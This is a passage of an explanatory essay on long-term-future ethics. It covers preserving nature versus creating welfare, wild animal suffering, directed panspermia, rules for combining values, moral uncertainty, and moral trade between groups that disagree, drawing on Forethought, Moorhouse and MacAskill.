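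He has serious doubts about this. He admits that his feeling about the redwood may be confused, and that it seems to depend on arbitrary things like the tree's size, age and charisma. He also sees that we can't get guidance from nature as a whole, because in the widest sense logging and styrofoam are part of nature too. His best guess is that much of the value of the future lies in radical change, and he thinks we should often replace a valuable thing with a better one when we can.

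Some readers feel no such respect. They suspect that it is just the love we evolved to feel for babies and families, which some people also feel for trees. This may be true, but evolution also explains why we love our children, and we don't conclude that children don't matter. The objection is stronger against the redwood, though. Children can be happy or miserable, which gives us a reason to care about them that doesn't depend on our love. If we explain away our respect for the redwood, we may have no other reason to care about the tree for its own sake.

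### Respecting a thing and producing more of it

Respecting something is different from wanting as much of it as possible. Suppose we could save two ancient forests from loggers by cutting down a third and selling the timber. Someone who wants as much ancient forest as possible should do so. Someone who respects ancient forests might refuse, just as a person who respects promises might refuse to break one even if breaking it would lead two other people to keep theirs.

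Carlsmith says that utilitarians sometimes ask him whether environmentalists want to "maximize Nature", and he thinks the question distorts what environmentalists care about. He describes the 2018 death of Sudan, the last male northern white rhino. People cried because an existing species was about to disappear, but they didn't mourn equally for all the possible species that never evolved.

Respect for existing things gives us no reason to create Wild world instead of Rich lives on a bare planet. But if Wild world is already there, respect counts against clearing it to make room for Rich lives. It also counts against replacing existing humans with happier beings. Because respect depends on what already exists, it is hard to express as a score for each future. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can fit every attitude of this kind into one consistent ranking of possible worlds.

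Respecting Earth's forests needn't mean giving up much. A civilisation that could reach 20 billion galaxies could leave one planet alone and build its richer systems elsewhere. It would give up far more if it also had to respect every lifeless world.

### Mars and more distant worlds

Mars has no known life, but it has a volcano more than 20 kilometres high and a canyon system about 4,000 kilometres long, both formed without design. If landscapes can have natural complexity, Mars has some, but much less than a rainforest, so there is less to protect on a view that requires both complexity and natural origin. Elliot's remark about improving barren land might even support bringing Mars to life. But he also suggests that the barrenness of a Greek island is better if humans didn't cause it, and humans didn't cause the barrenness of Mars.

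Whether we should preserve planets around distant stars depends on why we should preserve existing things. If the reason is our attachment to them, it doesn't apply to these planets, because nobody is attached to a planet that nobody has seen. Nebel regards this as a flaw in attachment views. He thinks we have reason to preserve remote planets even if destroying them would make way for more beautiful ones. But his example only compares planets with other planets, so someone could agree with him and still think that making room for a million happy people would justify destroying a lifeless planet.

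In 2019 the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed a compromise in which humanity would use no more than one eighth of the Solar System and leave the rest as wilderness. They pointed out that this limit is less strict than it sounds, because one eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's estimated iron ore reserves.

They chose an eighth because exponential growth would use up the rest quickly. Once a growing economy has used an eighth of its resources, its use has to double only three more times, to a quarter, a half and then all of them. If use grows by 3.5% a year, it doubles about every 20 years, which leaves the economy only about 60 years to change course.

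This is a good reason to stop early, but it concerns the danger of running out, not the value of untouched asteroids. It also doesn't apply to settling other galaxies. Nothing travels faster than light, so settlement across space can't keep growing exponentially. If a civilisation spreads in all directions at a constant speed, it has settled an eighth of the final volume when it has covered half the final distance. It would then have as much time left as it had used, which could be billions of years.

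### The cosmos as a nature preserve

Some environmentalists would go much further than Elvis and Milligan, and keep most of the reachable cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. An obvious objection is that this would prevent almost all the good lives that could exist. On Bostrom's lower estimate, the Virgo Supercluster could support 10²³ biological humans at a time, but only 10²¹ if a civilisation set aside 99% of it. On the total view, the preserve would forgo 99% of the value the supercluster could have contained, if those lives would have been good.

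Defenders of the preserve could argue that the dead worlds are valuable enough to make up for this. That is hard to believe, because most of them have little complexity and many probably resemble one another. Defenders could more easily reject the assumption that the missing lives are a loss, as person-affecting views do. Someone who cares above all about suffering may even be relieved that nobody will suffer there. If value has an upper limit, the remaining 1% might be enough to achieve nearly all of it. But these last three arguments don't give a dead planet any value of its own, and they would support leaving it empty just as strongly if it were a heap of mining waste.

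A temporary preserve is much easier to justify than a permanent one, because settlement is hard to undo and a civilisation that leaves a galaxy alone can still settle it later. It could wait a million years, learn far more about what is worth building or sparing, and still settle most of what it can reach today. It would need some way to stop impatient settlers from leaving early, since the first to arrive might take everything.

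## Wild animals: where welfare and preservation conflict

Preserving a forest also preserves the lives its animals lead, and those lives may be mostly bad. On the total view, Wild world could score anywhere from −49,200 to +50,800, depending on *w*, the unknown average welfare of its animals. If *w* is below −0.008, that future is worse than an empty planet.

An ecocentrist values the thousand species and their ecosystem whether or not the animals enjoy themselves, and so doesn't need to know *w*. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the animals, including how they feel, and still disagree about whether to create this future or prevent it.

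### Why many people think suffering predominates

The usual argument starts from how animals reproduce:

1. Many species have far more young than can survive. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, reports that a trout lays 200 to 6,000 eggs in a breeding season and a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000.
2. If a population stays the same size, each pair leaves on average only two offspring that live to breed. Nearly all the others die young.
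3. They die of hunger or disease, or because something eats them, and these deaths often hurt.
4. An animal that dies within days has had little time to enjoy anything, so it suffers more than it enjoys.
5. Such animals greatly outnumber adults, so the average life contains more suffering than enjoyment.

The first two steps are sound biology, but the others are less certain. Many eggs die before the embryo can feel anything, although Sivula thinks very many still become sentient. The last step also moves from a claim about *most* lives to a claim about the *average* life, but a few long, pleasant lives could outweigh many short, slightly bad ones.

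Suppose a pair of frogs produces 10,000 eggs, and 9,000 die before they can feel. Of the remaining 1,000, two live to breed and 998 die as tadpoles. If each of those 998 deaths involves 0.1 units of suffering, each adult needs about 50 units of enjoyment to offset them. If each involves 0.001 units, half a unit per adult is enough. Nobody has measured how much a tadpole suffers when a fish swallows it, so even if we know how many tadpoles die, we may not know whether *w* is positive.

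### Ng's model and its correction

In 1995, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng tried to derive the conclusion from evolutionary theory. Feelings help animals reproduce by making success more attractive than failure, but producing them takes energy and other resources. Ng reasoned that natural selection should produce the largest possible gap between how success and failure feel for a given amount of resources. He offered a proof that suffering exceeds enjoyment when failures outnumber successes, and called this result the Buddhist Premise.

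Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found a mistake in the proof. Let *n* be the number of animals that fail to reproduce for each one that succeeds. Each success uses an amount of resources *E* on enjoyment, and each failure uses *S* on suffering. The average per animal is fixed at *M*:

(*E* + *nS*)/(*n* + 1) = *M*

In their illustration, resources *C* produce a feeling of strength ln(α*C* + 1), where α is how efficiently resources become feeling. When failure is common, making every failure a little more painful uses a lot of resources in total. Natural selection therefore favours milder suffering, and the best division is *E* = *nS* + (*n* − 1)/α. Groff explains in a post about the paper that Ng's intuitive argument had missed this effect.

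If nine animals fail for each one that succeeds and α is 1, whether enjoyment or suffering predominates depends on *M*. When *M* is 1, the successful animal gets about 2.3 units of enjoyment and the nine failures suffer about 0.1 each, or 0.95 in total, so enjoyment predominates. When *M* is 3, the successful animal gets about 3.0 units and the failures suffer about 0.8 each, or 7.2 in total, so suffering predominates. This fits Groff and Ng's suggestion that the balance may lean further towards suffering in species with more intense experiences.

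Nobody knows the values of *M* or α for a trout. The model also assumes that enjoyment and suffering take the same resources to produce, and treats a whole life as one success or failure. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, commented on Groff's post that he had never considered Ng's result more than extremely weak evidence that suffering predominates. Groff agreed that such arguments deserve little weight. The correction still matters because Groff found that many writers had relied on the 1995 result, often by citing several sources that all cited it.

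Tomasik would rather watch videos of wild animals, read about their lives and judge how they feel, though he admits this makes it easy to read human feelings into them. He believes that no amount of pleasure in other animals can outweigh unbearable suffering, so for him suffering predominates in nature even if the average, *w*, is positive.

### The case for better lives

Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) that wild animals may often have much better lives than people assume. Kills are easy to notice and remember, but many animals spend far more time feeding, resting and exploring, and may find much of this mildly pleasant. If so, people who judge nature by its most dramatic moments will underestimate *w*.

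Browning and Veit don't claim to have settled the question. They think that people on both sides rely mostly on intuition. Their earlier commentary, *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals* (Veit and Browning, 2021), called for scientists to study wild animals with the methods they already use for captive ones. But a review quoted by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that animal welfare science is biased towards negative experiences. The evidence for suffering may therefore look stronger partly because researchers have looked for suffering more often.

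*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an unsigned manuscript, finds the hopeful arguments weak. It cites evidence that punishments usually change behaviour more effectively than rewards, which could lead natural selection to favour pain. However, rewards could still be much more common than punishments, even if each punishment is more effective. The hopeful picture seems most plausible for animals that live long enough to have an ordinary day, and much less plausible for the tadpoles. In a talk about the 2019 paper, Groff suggested that enjoyment may predominate in some species, so a civilisation might have to estimate *w* separately for each species.

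### How many animals, and which of them feel

Small animals are so numerous that their welfare could determine the total. Callaghan and colleagues estimated in 2021 that there are about 50 billion wild birds, with a wide margin of error. Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that ants, which are only one family of insects, number about 20 quadrillion, or about 400,000 for every bird.

Suppose the average bird has a welfare of +1 and the average ant −0.00001. The birds' total is then 50 billion and the ants' is −200 billion. Even if there were only a 50% chance that ants feel anything, their expected total would be −100 billion, twice the size of the birds' total. If the ants' lives were slightly good instead, ants would still account for most of the combined total, but it would be positive.

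According to *Mitigating Human Impacts on Wild Animal Welfare*, people increasingly recognise that all vertebrates are sentient. It is less certain that insects are, but the scientists and philosophers who signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in 2024 thought there was at least a realistic possibility that insects have conscious experience. Even if we knew that ants felt something, we would still have to decide, as in the problem of Vast and modest, whether a huge number of faint feelings can outweigh a smaller number of strong ones.

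The same uncertainty affects judgements about the past. In *Was Evolution Worth It?*, Kahane argues that quadrillions of sentient beings had suffered before the first humans appeared, so the world was probably already far worse than nothing. He doubts that humanity has made up for this or ever will. If Browning and Veit's picture is right, humanity has much less to make up for.

### Deer, wilderness and lions

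Environmentalists and defenders of animals often oppose the same development, but for different reasons. In *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980), J. Baird Callicott argued that the land ethic and animal liberation are incompatible. Animal liberationists consider whether each animal suffers, whereas followers of Leopold's land ethic consider how each animal affects the biotic community. The land ethic can therefore require people to shoot some deer when there are so many that they are stripping a forest.

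Mark Sagoff argued in 1984 that animal liberation and environmentalism were incompatible. If we have a duty to prevent animal suffering, he reasoned, we should start in the wild, where so many animals starve or die violently. He suggested, though not seriously, that animal liberationists should turn national parks into humanely managed farms.

Callicott later tried to reconcile the two sides by allowing that people have duties to animals as well as to the land. This helps when we can meet both duties, but to decide whether to shoot the deer, we would still need to know how much the forest matters compared with them.

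Sagoff expected the idea of farming the parks to count against animal liberation, but some philosophers now take the underlying concern about wild animals' welfare seriously. *How Should We Help Wild Animals Cope with Climate Change?*, a paper on the endangered Iberian lynx, quotes Kyle Johannsen's view that at worst most wild animals "do not have lives worth living". It considers captivity as a last resort to save the lynx, and notes that this could in theory also reduce individual animals' suffering.

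Jeff McMahan went further in *The Meat Eaters* (2010). His argument is roughly as follows:

1. An animal's suffering is bad for the animal, whether a person or a lion causes it.
2. Predators cause a great deal of suffering.
3. So if we could gradually replace carnivorous species with herbivorous ones, without causing more harm than we prevented, we would have a reason to do so.

McMahan doesn't recommend trying this now, because ecosystems are complicated and we would probably make things worse. The argument also assumes a way to keep the herbivores from multiplying and starving, which would otherwise be an obvious objection. A more basic objection is that lions and tigers are valuable as species. McMahan replies that the criteria biologists use to separate species have no moral importance. An ecocentrist can answer that the boundary needn't matter in itself, because losing the tiger means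 losing a form of life with a long history and a place in an ecosystem, and a new herbivore has neither.

### Intervene, shrink or leave alone

Present ignorance lets the two sides agree to leave most wild animals alone. An ecocentrist wants to keep nature wild, and a utilitarian may fear that interfering would cause more suffering. A civilisation that could alter ecosystems safely would lose the second reason and would have to choose. The table gives the total welfare of Wild world under three policies, leaving any freed land unused:

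| Policy | If *w* starts at −0.1 | If *w* starts at +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the animals alone | −9,200 | 10,800 |
| Shrink each species from 100 animals to 10 | −200 | 1,800 |
| Keep their numbers and raise *w* by 0.2 | 10,800 | 30,800 |

Shrinking the populations is an improvement only if the animals' lives are bad, so a civilisation would need to know whether *w* is positive before trying it. To raise welfare, it would only need to know whether a change made the animals better off. The two policies can also overlap. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* suggests that reducing a population below the largest number its habitat can support could improve the lives of the animals that remain.

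Some interventions would disturb an ecosystem less than others. Johannsen (2022) argues against destroying habitats to prevent bad lives, and explores using gene editing to give "genetic painkillers" to the young of species that have huge numbers of offspring. Fish would still eat tadpoles, but the deaths would hurt less. An ecocentrist who cares about how an ecosystem works could accept this more easily than the end of predation. Someone who values natural complexity might still object, because people would have designed part of these animals.

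The editing might also need constant maintenance. If pain helps tadpoles escape danger, those that lose the edit will survive more often, and natural selection will slowly bring the pain back. A civilisation would then have to manage its wild animals indefinitely, which is roughly what defenders of wilderness hope to avoid.

### Whether variety is a reason to keep predators

Livermore looks for a reason to resist managing nature to reduce animal suffering that doesn't depend on ecosystems having value of their own. He imagines a Managed Nature Program that gives prey animals contraceptives and gives predators a vegetarian diet and painless toys to hunt. It would reduce suffering more cheaply than humane farming rules, which in his example cost $1,000 for each unit of suffering they prevent. He thinks there may still be reasons to favour the farming rules and oppose the programme.

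One possible reason to treat farm and wild animals differently is that people bred farm animals to depend on humans, and so owe them more. Another is that respecting wild animals means letting them lead their own lives. This seems right for an adult elk, but it is hard to see how it applies to an animal that dies an hour after hatching and has almost no life to lead.

Livermore's own suggestion rests on heteric welfarism, his view that more varied experience makes a world better. Wild animals experience the world in far more ways than domestic ones do, and managing them might make their lives more alike. That loss of variety could count against the programme even if the programme prevented a lot of suffering.

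Livermore's view gives less reason to preserve predation than this suggests. He values variety only among good experiences, so the terror of a hunted deer adds nothing. The wolf's excitement might add something, but the toys could preserve some of that excitement. Deer that lived to old age might also have pleasures that few wild deer have now.

Repetition adds little to Livermore's diversity index, so if a hundred wolves hunt in much the same way, ten would provide nearly as much variety. A civilisation could therefore keep every kind of predator in a few reserves and end predation everywhere else. His argument gives it a reason to keep some wild places, but not to keep them at their present size.

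### Spreading life to lifeless planets

A civilisation could also give rise to wild animals on lifeless planets through directed panspermia, which means deliberately sending microbes that might evolve into complex life. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg expects this to become practical very soon, even for small countries and rich individuals, because the cargo is microscopic.

Sivula argues from four premises that we have a duty to seed other planets with life unless something outweighs that duty. The first is that Earth can support life for only another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some red dwarf stars will shine for trillions. The others are that life is valuable in itself, that it may be rare in our galaxy, and that humanity might die out before spreading it anywhere.

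The second premise supports different missions depending on which life has value. Someone who values every living thing can be satisfied with a planet of bacteria, while someone who values only complex life has to hope that evolution produces it. If the galaxy is already full of life, there is less reason to add more, except for people who care especially about life related to us. Ecocentrists could support or oppose these missions. Holmes Rolston thinks even Jupiter deserves respect as a natural formation, which suggests leaving lifeless planets as they are.

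Sending microbes to another planet could also destroy life already there. Gros (2016), in *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets*, would exclude any planet with multicellular life, but finds planets with only primitive life much harder to judge. Sivula thinks better detection could reduce this risk. He considers suffering a more serious objection, and would delay sending microbes until researchers know more about it.

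In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2022), Gary O'Brien argues that suffering on a seeded planet is predictable, because the features of natural selection that make it so common on Earth, such as competition for scarce resources, would operate there too. He also argues that creators have duties to the sentient beings they create, and that nobody could fulfil those duties here because the animals would live light years away, perhaps billions of years after the launch. This second argument applies even if the animals' lives are not bad on average, just as parents who plan to abandon a child act wrongly even if the child may do well.

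Critics sometimes object that anyone who opposes creating wild animals elsewhere should also want to exterminate those on Earth. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* replies that we can condemn conceiving a child in order to abandon it without wanting to kill orphans. This reply explains why opponents need not favor killing wild animals, but it doesn't address contraception. Someone who thinks it wrong to start wild lives on another planet because those lives would be bad has the same reason to welcome fewer wild births on Earth.

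Sandberg and the ethicist Asher Soryl wrote a study of the question together. One leans towards the view that life is valuable in itself and the other towards the view that only welfare counts, but both think humanity should wait. Estimating the value of seeding requires assumptions about how often microbes would survive, whether feeling would evolve, how many animals would live, and whether their welfare would resemble that of animals on Earth. It also requires putting a value on life apart from welfare. We have only Earth to base the biological assumptions on, and seeding more planets would multiply any mistake.

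Waiting is risky because humanity may not survive to act on what it learns. Sivula cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance that humanity won't survive the next century. Suppose seeding is worth either +100 or −100, with equal probability, and a century of research would reveal which. Seeding now has an expected value of 0. Waiting is worth about 42, since humanity has a five-in-six chance of surviving and, if it does, a one-in-two chance of learning that seeding is good. With these payoffs and this chance of survival, only someone already more than about 86% sure that seeding is good should start now. If research could never reveal the answer, waiting would not have this advantage.

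People who value life but fear creating suffering could also bring microbes to planets that will not stay habitable for long. On Earth, animals appeared roughly three billion years after the first microbes. If evolution were no faster elsewhere, a planet that stayed habitable for one billion years would have microbes but probably nothing that could suffer. Gros defends bringing life to planets where it will eventually die out, arguing that death is as much a part of the life cycle as birth. This compromise should appeal to people who value bacteria for their own sake, but it offers very little to those who hoped the microbes would evolve into animals.

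## Combining welfare, variety and nature in one future

Sending life to planets that will only ever have microbes is an attempt to satisfy two groups of people at once. A civilisation with many planets could try this on a larger scale, giving some to blissful minds and some to rich, varied lives, and leaving others wild. For anyone who values all three, the best future may contain some of each, depending on how the values combine. Under the simplest rule, every planet would go to a single use.

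### Rules for combining values

Suppose a civilisation can use its resources for only two things, minds and wild nature. It gives a share *s* to minds and leaves the remaining 1 − *s* wild. It thinks a given amount of resources does three times as much good when it goes to minds.

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, 3*s* + (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of resources that goes to minds and the rest goes to nature. Moving 1% of the resources from nature to minds adds 0.03 and subtracts 0.01. The net gain is the same however little nature is left, so the rule gives minds everything, and it would do so even if the weights were 1.01 and 1. If the same resources made only a quarter as many minds, the weight on minds would fall to 0.75 and the rule would give nature everything.

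Diminishing returns lead to a mixture of minds and nature. Suppose a share *s* of resources goes to minds and the rest to nature, and the value of the future is 3 ln(*s*) + ln(1 − *s*). A logarithm rises more and more slowly, so the first forests add far more value than the last. The best division is the one where a little more for either side would add the same value. That happens when 3/*s* = 1/(1 − *s*), so minds get 75%. In general, if minds have weight *a* and nature has weight *b*, minds get a share of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

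With logarithms, the best share doesn't depend on the resources needed to produce each good. If engineers learn to make ten times as many minds from the same resources, 3 ln(*s*) becomes 3 ln(10*s*), which only adds a constant. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* notes that preferences like these, which give each good a fixed share of the budget whatever its price, can model how people behave today. With other kinds of diminishing returns, the best share does depend on the resources needed, as the second row of the table shows.

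| Rule | Best share for minds | Best share if minds become ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: 3*s* + (1 − *s*) | 100% | 100% |
| Square roots: 3√*s* + √(1 − *s*) | 90% | About 99% |
| Logarithms: 3 ln(*s*) + ln(1 − *s*) | 75% | 75% |
| Product: *s* × (1 − *s*) | 50% | 50% |
| Weighted sum, with at least 20% left wild | 80% | 80% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the goodness of a future may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, in which case how much each factor adds depends on the others. If a future scores 0.8 out of 1 on each of five factors, its average is 0.8 but its product is only about 0.33. If any factor is 0, the future is worth nothing. They compare such a future to the life of a person who has severe depression but is doing well in every other way. The comparison makes sense for things that people need in order to enjoy the rest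 of their lives, but wild nature doesn't seem to be one of them. A galaxy of flourishing people might be worse for having no forests, but it is hard to believe that it would be worthless.

The logarithmic rule has the same problem, but worse, because ln(0) is minus infinity. A fixed minimum is less extreme. The civilisation sets aside some resources for each value and uses the rest however it likes, much as countries set aside national parks. Choosing the minimum is difficult, since a future with 19.9% of its land wild is hardly different from one with 20%. It also matters whether the minimum is a share or an amount. A fifth of the 20 billion galaxies within reach is four billion, whereas someone who asked for a fixed amount might be content with one planet.

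People can also apply different rules to different values. Suppose someone values minds in proportion to the resources they receive, but values nature by the logarithm of its resources, so that a future with *M* units for minds and *N* for nature is worth *M* + 10 ln(*N*). The best amount of nature is then 10 units, whether the civilisation has 100 units in total or a million. Anyone who values each additional unit of nature less than the last, but values each additional happy life equally, should therefore want a nature reserve of fixed size.

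### A narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill rate futures on a scale from 0 (extinction) to 1 (a best feasible future). They call a future near-best, or a eutopia, if it is worth at least 0.9, and mostly great if it is worth at least 0.5. They argue that very few of the futures that might happen would be even mostly great if nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes.

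They illustrate this with a product of five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average score is about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034, while one in a thousand scores 0.48 or more. Only about 1.5% of futures score at least half that, or 0.24.

A product of positive factors can't represent a future worse than nothing. A civilisation that spread miserable animals across a billion planets would score close to 0, about the same as one that died out. Allowing negative factors doesn't help, because two negative factors would multiply to give a positive score. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left negative futures out to keep their argument focused, and that he doesn't think such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore. But the omission affects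 the model's practical implications. If every future is at least slightly good, making civilisation bigger can only help, but it may make a terrible future worse.

In their main argument, they sort moral views by whether value has an upper limit, then consider how much of the possible value a typical future would achieve under each view. This argument doesn't rely on the product.

On views where value has no upper limit, Moorhouse and MacAskill take value to grow in proportion to the resources that people use well. A perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. They think filling every galaxy would not be enough either, because the best use of resources is probably far better than nearly all the others. Their evidence includes a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as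 intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built, but a hedonist who thinks Uniform bliss is 12.5 times as good as Rich lives already agrees that a universe of rich lives would fall far short of mostly great.

If the universe is vast and contains many other civilisations, a view that limits the value of the whole universe works in practice like one with no limit. Humanity can change the total value only slightly, and a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight, so value rises almost in proportion to the good humanity adds. Similarly, the average view works like a critical-level view when enough other lives exist.

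Someone could instead put a limit on the difference humanity makes. The result then depends on whether we subtract the bad from the good before or after applying the limit. Suppose *x* units of good are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), which never reaches 1. One civilisation produces 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another produces 5 units of good and nothing bad. If we subtract first, the civilisations have 9 and 5 units, which are worth 0.9 and 0.83, so the first is better. If we apply the formula to good and bad separately and then subtract, the first gets 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41 and the second still gets 0.83, so the second is better.

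Counting good and bad separately makes a view extremely sensitive to suffering. Suppose Common-sense utopia, which occupies one solar system, gets halfway to the upper limit on value, and bad things count as much as good ones. A civilisation that filled every reachable galaxy with wonderful lives but contained one solar system's worth of misery would score almost 1 for the good and lose about 0.5 for the bad, so it would fall just short of being mostly great. Someone who held this view might not want even one nature reserve if its animals were miserable.

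Only the version that subtracts first makes a mostly great future easy to reach, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. On this version, if a million galaxies of happiness exactly balanced a million galaxies of misery, the future would be no better than extinction, yet adding one Common-sense utopia would make it mostly great. This version may also favour extinction if there is no limit to how bad things can get, because a small chance of a terrible future would outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

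These are real difficulties, but every view here has some. A view without limits implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of Common-sense utopia, which seems no easier to accept. The argument shows that many kinds of view are demanding, not that a demanding view is probably true.

People can still hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would achieve less than 1% of its possible value on average, and now puts the figure at 5% to 10%. Moorhouse says that even a future with a hundred-thousandth of the possible value could be vastly better than the present, and that its joys and discoveries would be real.

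### Acting without knowing which theory is true

Even a civilisation that had studied every ethical theory might not know which to believe. Suppose it thinks hedonism is 60% likely to be true and ecocentrism 40%. It could treat this uncertainty like any other risk, by multiplying the value each theory gives a future by that theory's probability, adding the results, and choosing the future with the highest total.

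This requires a common unit. Under hedonism, Uniform bliss is worth 100,000 units of pleasure, but neither theory includes a way to convert the value of an ecosystem into units of pleasure. We could assign a value of 1 to the best future under each theory and 0 to an empty planet. If *w* is 0, Uniform bliss scores 0.6 and Wild world just over 0.4. But this scale assumes that equally much is at stake under both theories. If we instead assumed that twice as much was at stake under ecocentrism, Wild world would score higher.

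Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much can depend on the choice of unit. They imagine someone who divides her confidence equally between three views: one on which value has no limits, one on which it has an upper and a lower limit, and one on which it has only an upper limit. She must choose between two options:

| Option | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
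| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view makes the ambitious option far worse than extinction, because in this example the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000 on the view with only an upper limit. Adjusting the views so that each one's values have the same spread across possible futures makes the cautious option slightly better than the ambitious one.

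A third method compares the views in pairs. The two views with no lower limit seem to agree about how bad suffering is, and the two with an upper limit seem to agree about how good happiness is, so she can link all three. By this method, the ambitious option is far better.

The first method, which always sets the value of the best feasible future at 1, faces a good objection. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a view without limits, this made the best feasible future correspondingly better, so the method would give everything smaller less than a billionth of its previous weight on that view. It would be absurd for a moral view to lose its influence because the universe turned out to be bigger. Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that views without limits should have more influence when every option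 is better than extinction. But they don't claim to have found the right method, and someone whose choice depends on the method has little reason to trust any one of the totals.

Dividing resources between the two theories avoids the need for a common unit of value. The civilisation could use 60% of its resources as hedonism recommends and 40% as ecocentrism recommends. It would then have blissful minds with 60,000 units of pleasure in total, and a large area of wilderness.

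This isn't fair to every theory, because what we build for one theory can be bad according to another. If *w* were −0.5, 40 units of Wild world would contain 40,000 animals with a total welfare of −20,000, which would cancel a third of the pleasure. Dividing by probability also doesn't account for how much each theory needs. Forethought argues that some views can be almost fully satisfied with a tiny share of the resources, and that we should give them that share when we are unsure. For example, leaving Earth's forests alone uses only one planet and would satisfy many people who love nature.

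### Trade between people who disagree

People who are certain of their views may still disagree. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges after which both sides think the world is better or that they have met their moral obligations more fully. For instance, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie not dropping litter.

Such trades work best when people care about different places or amounts. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want something like Common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much total welfare as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. Environmentalists could make a similar bargain if they care only about Earth, but not if they want most of the cosmos as a nature preserve, because they and the minority would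 then want the same galaxies.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* considers a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of winning control of the future, which is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. Both could do better by compromising if the ecologists care more about the number of species than the number of animals. Wild world has a thousand species with 100 animals each. Reducing each species to 10 animals would preserve every species and, if the animals' lives are bad, remove about 90% of the harm. If the ecologists value this outcome at 70 and the welfarists at 90, both should prefer it to fighting.

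Trade helps much less when two groups each want all the resources. A hedonist who wants only bliss and someone who values only pleasure in worthwhile things could split the resources evenly, or they could look for a use that suits them both, such as creating blissful minds that take all their pleasure in a beautiful proof. But if each of these minds needs twice the resources of a simpler one, the hedonist gets no more pleasure than from simpler minds made with half the resources. Even a perfect compromise would at most double what each side gets from an even split.

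People with similar views may have the least to trade. Forethought gives the example of two people who both value worship but believe in different gods, so they can't find one act of worship that satisfies both. Two hedonists who disagree about which kind of mind feels the most pleasure would have the same problem. Either of them might easily reach an agreement with someone who wants to protect a coral reef.

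Large groups can gain much more if they have even a weak interest in common. *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy full of simulations of himself 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, but he values the civilisations whoever owns the galaxy. Acting separately, they all simulate themselves. If they all build civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something he values a thousandth as much, and is 1,000 times better off by his own standards. But each would prefer to keep simulating himself while everyone else builds civilisations. Governments usually solve this kind of problem with taxes.

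### Threats and those who cannot bargain

People who can trade can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, she has more to spend on things he considers worthless. In both cases, Bob would probably prefer that Alice did not exist.

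Forethought worries that threats could destroy most of the value of a future built on compromise. On views that give bad things more weight than good ones, this could happen even if people used only a small share of resources to carry out threats. People with the right moral view might also be the least willing to make threats, and so lose resources to everyone else. If some threats are carried out, Forethought expects a mostly great future only on the view that subtracts bad from good before applying a limit, and only if bad things don't count for much more than good ones. If a civilisation could prevent threats, the outlook would be good on every view with a limit that people can nearly reach. Forethought says it has not studied the subject closely. Researchers have published very little about threats because learning about them can sometimes make them more likely.

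Bargaining also favours those who already have something to offer, so a trade can satisfy everyone who takes part and still be a disaster. Forethought notes that chickens can't organise, strike or speak up for themselves. Wild animals and minds that don't yet exist are in the same position, so a trade protects them only if somebody with resources cares about them. And if a few people hold all the power, there may be nobody to bargain for the correct view.

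### Viatopia

A civilisation that doesn't trust its present views could put off the largest decisions until it understands them better. This is the idea behind viatopia. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* compares it to a good education, which helps a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do with her life. MacAskill suggests that a viatopia might have plenty of material wealth, little risk of catastrophe, ways to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win.

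MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but most past utopias now look awful. Others, following Karl Popper, would solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this won't help a society that faces many huge problems at once and has to decide, for example, whether to develop a powerful technology quickly for its benefits or slowly for safety.

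His precise definition is less cautious than the general idea. A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society about to toss a coin between the best feasible future and extinction would qualify, even though it would be about to lose all its options. For people who don't think we can measure value this way, he suggests instead requiring a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, which would rule out the coin toss.

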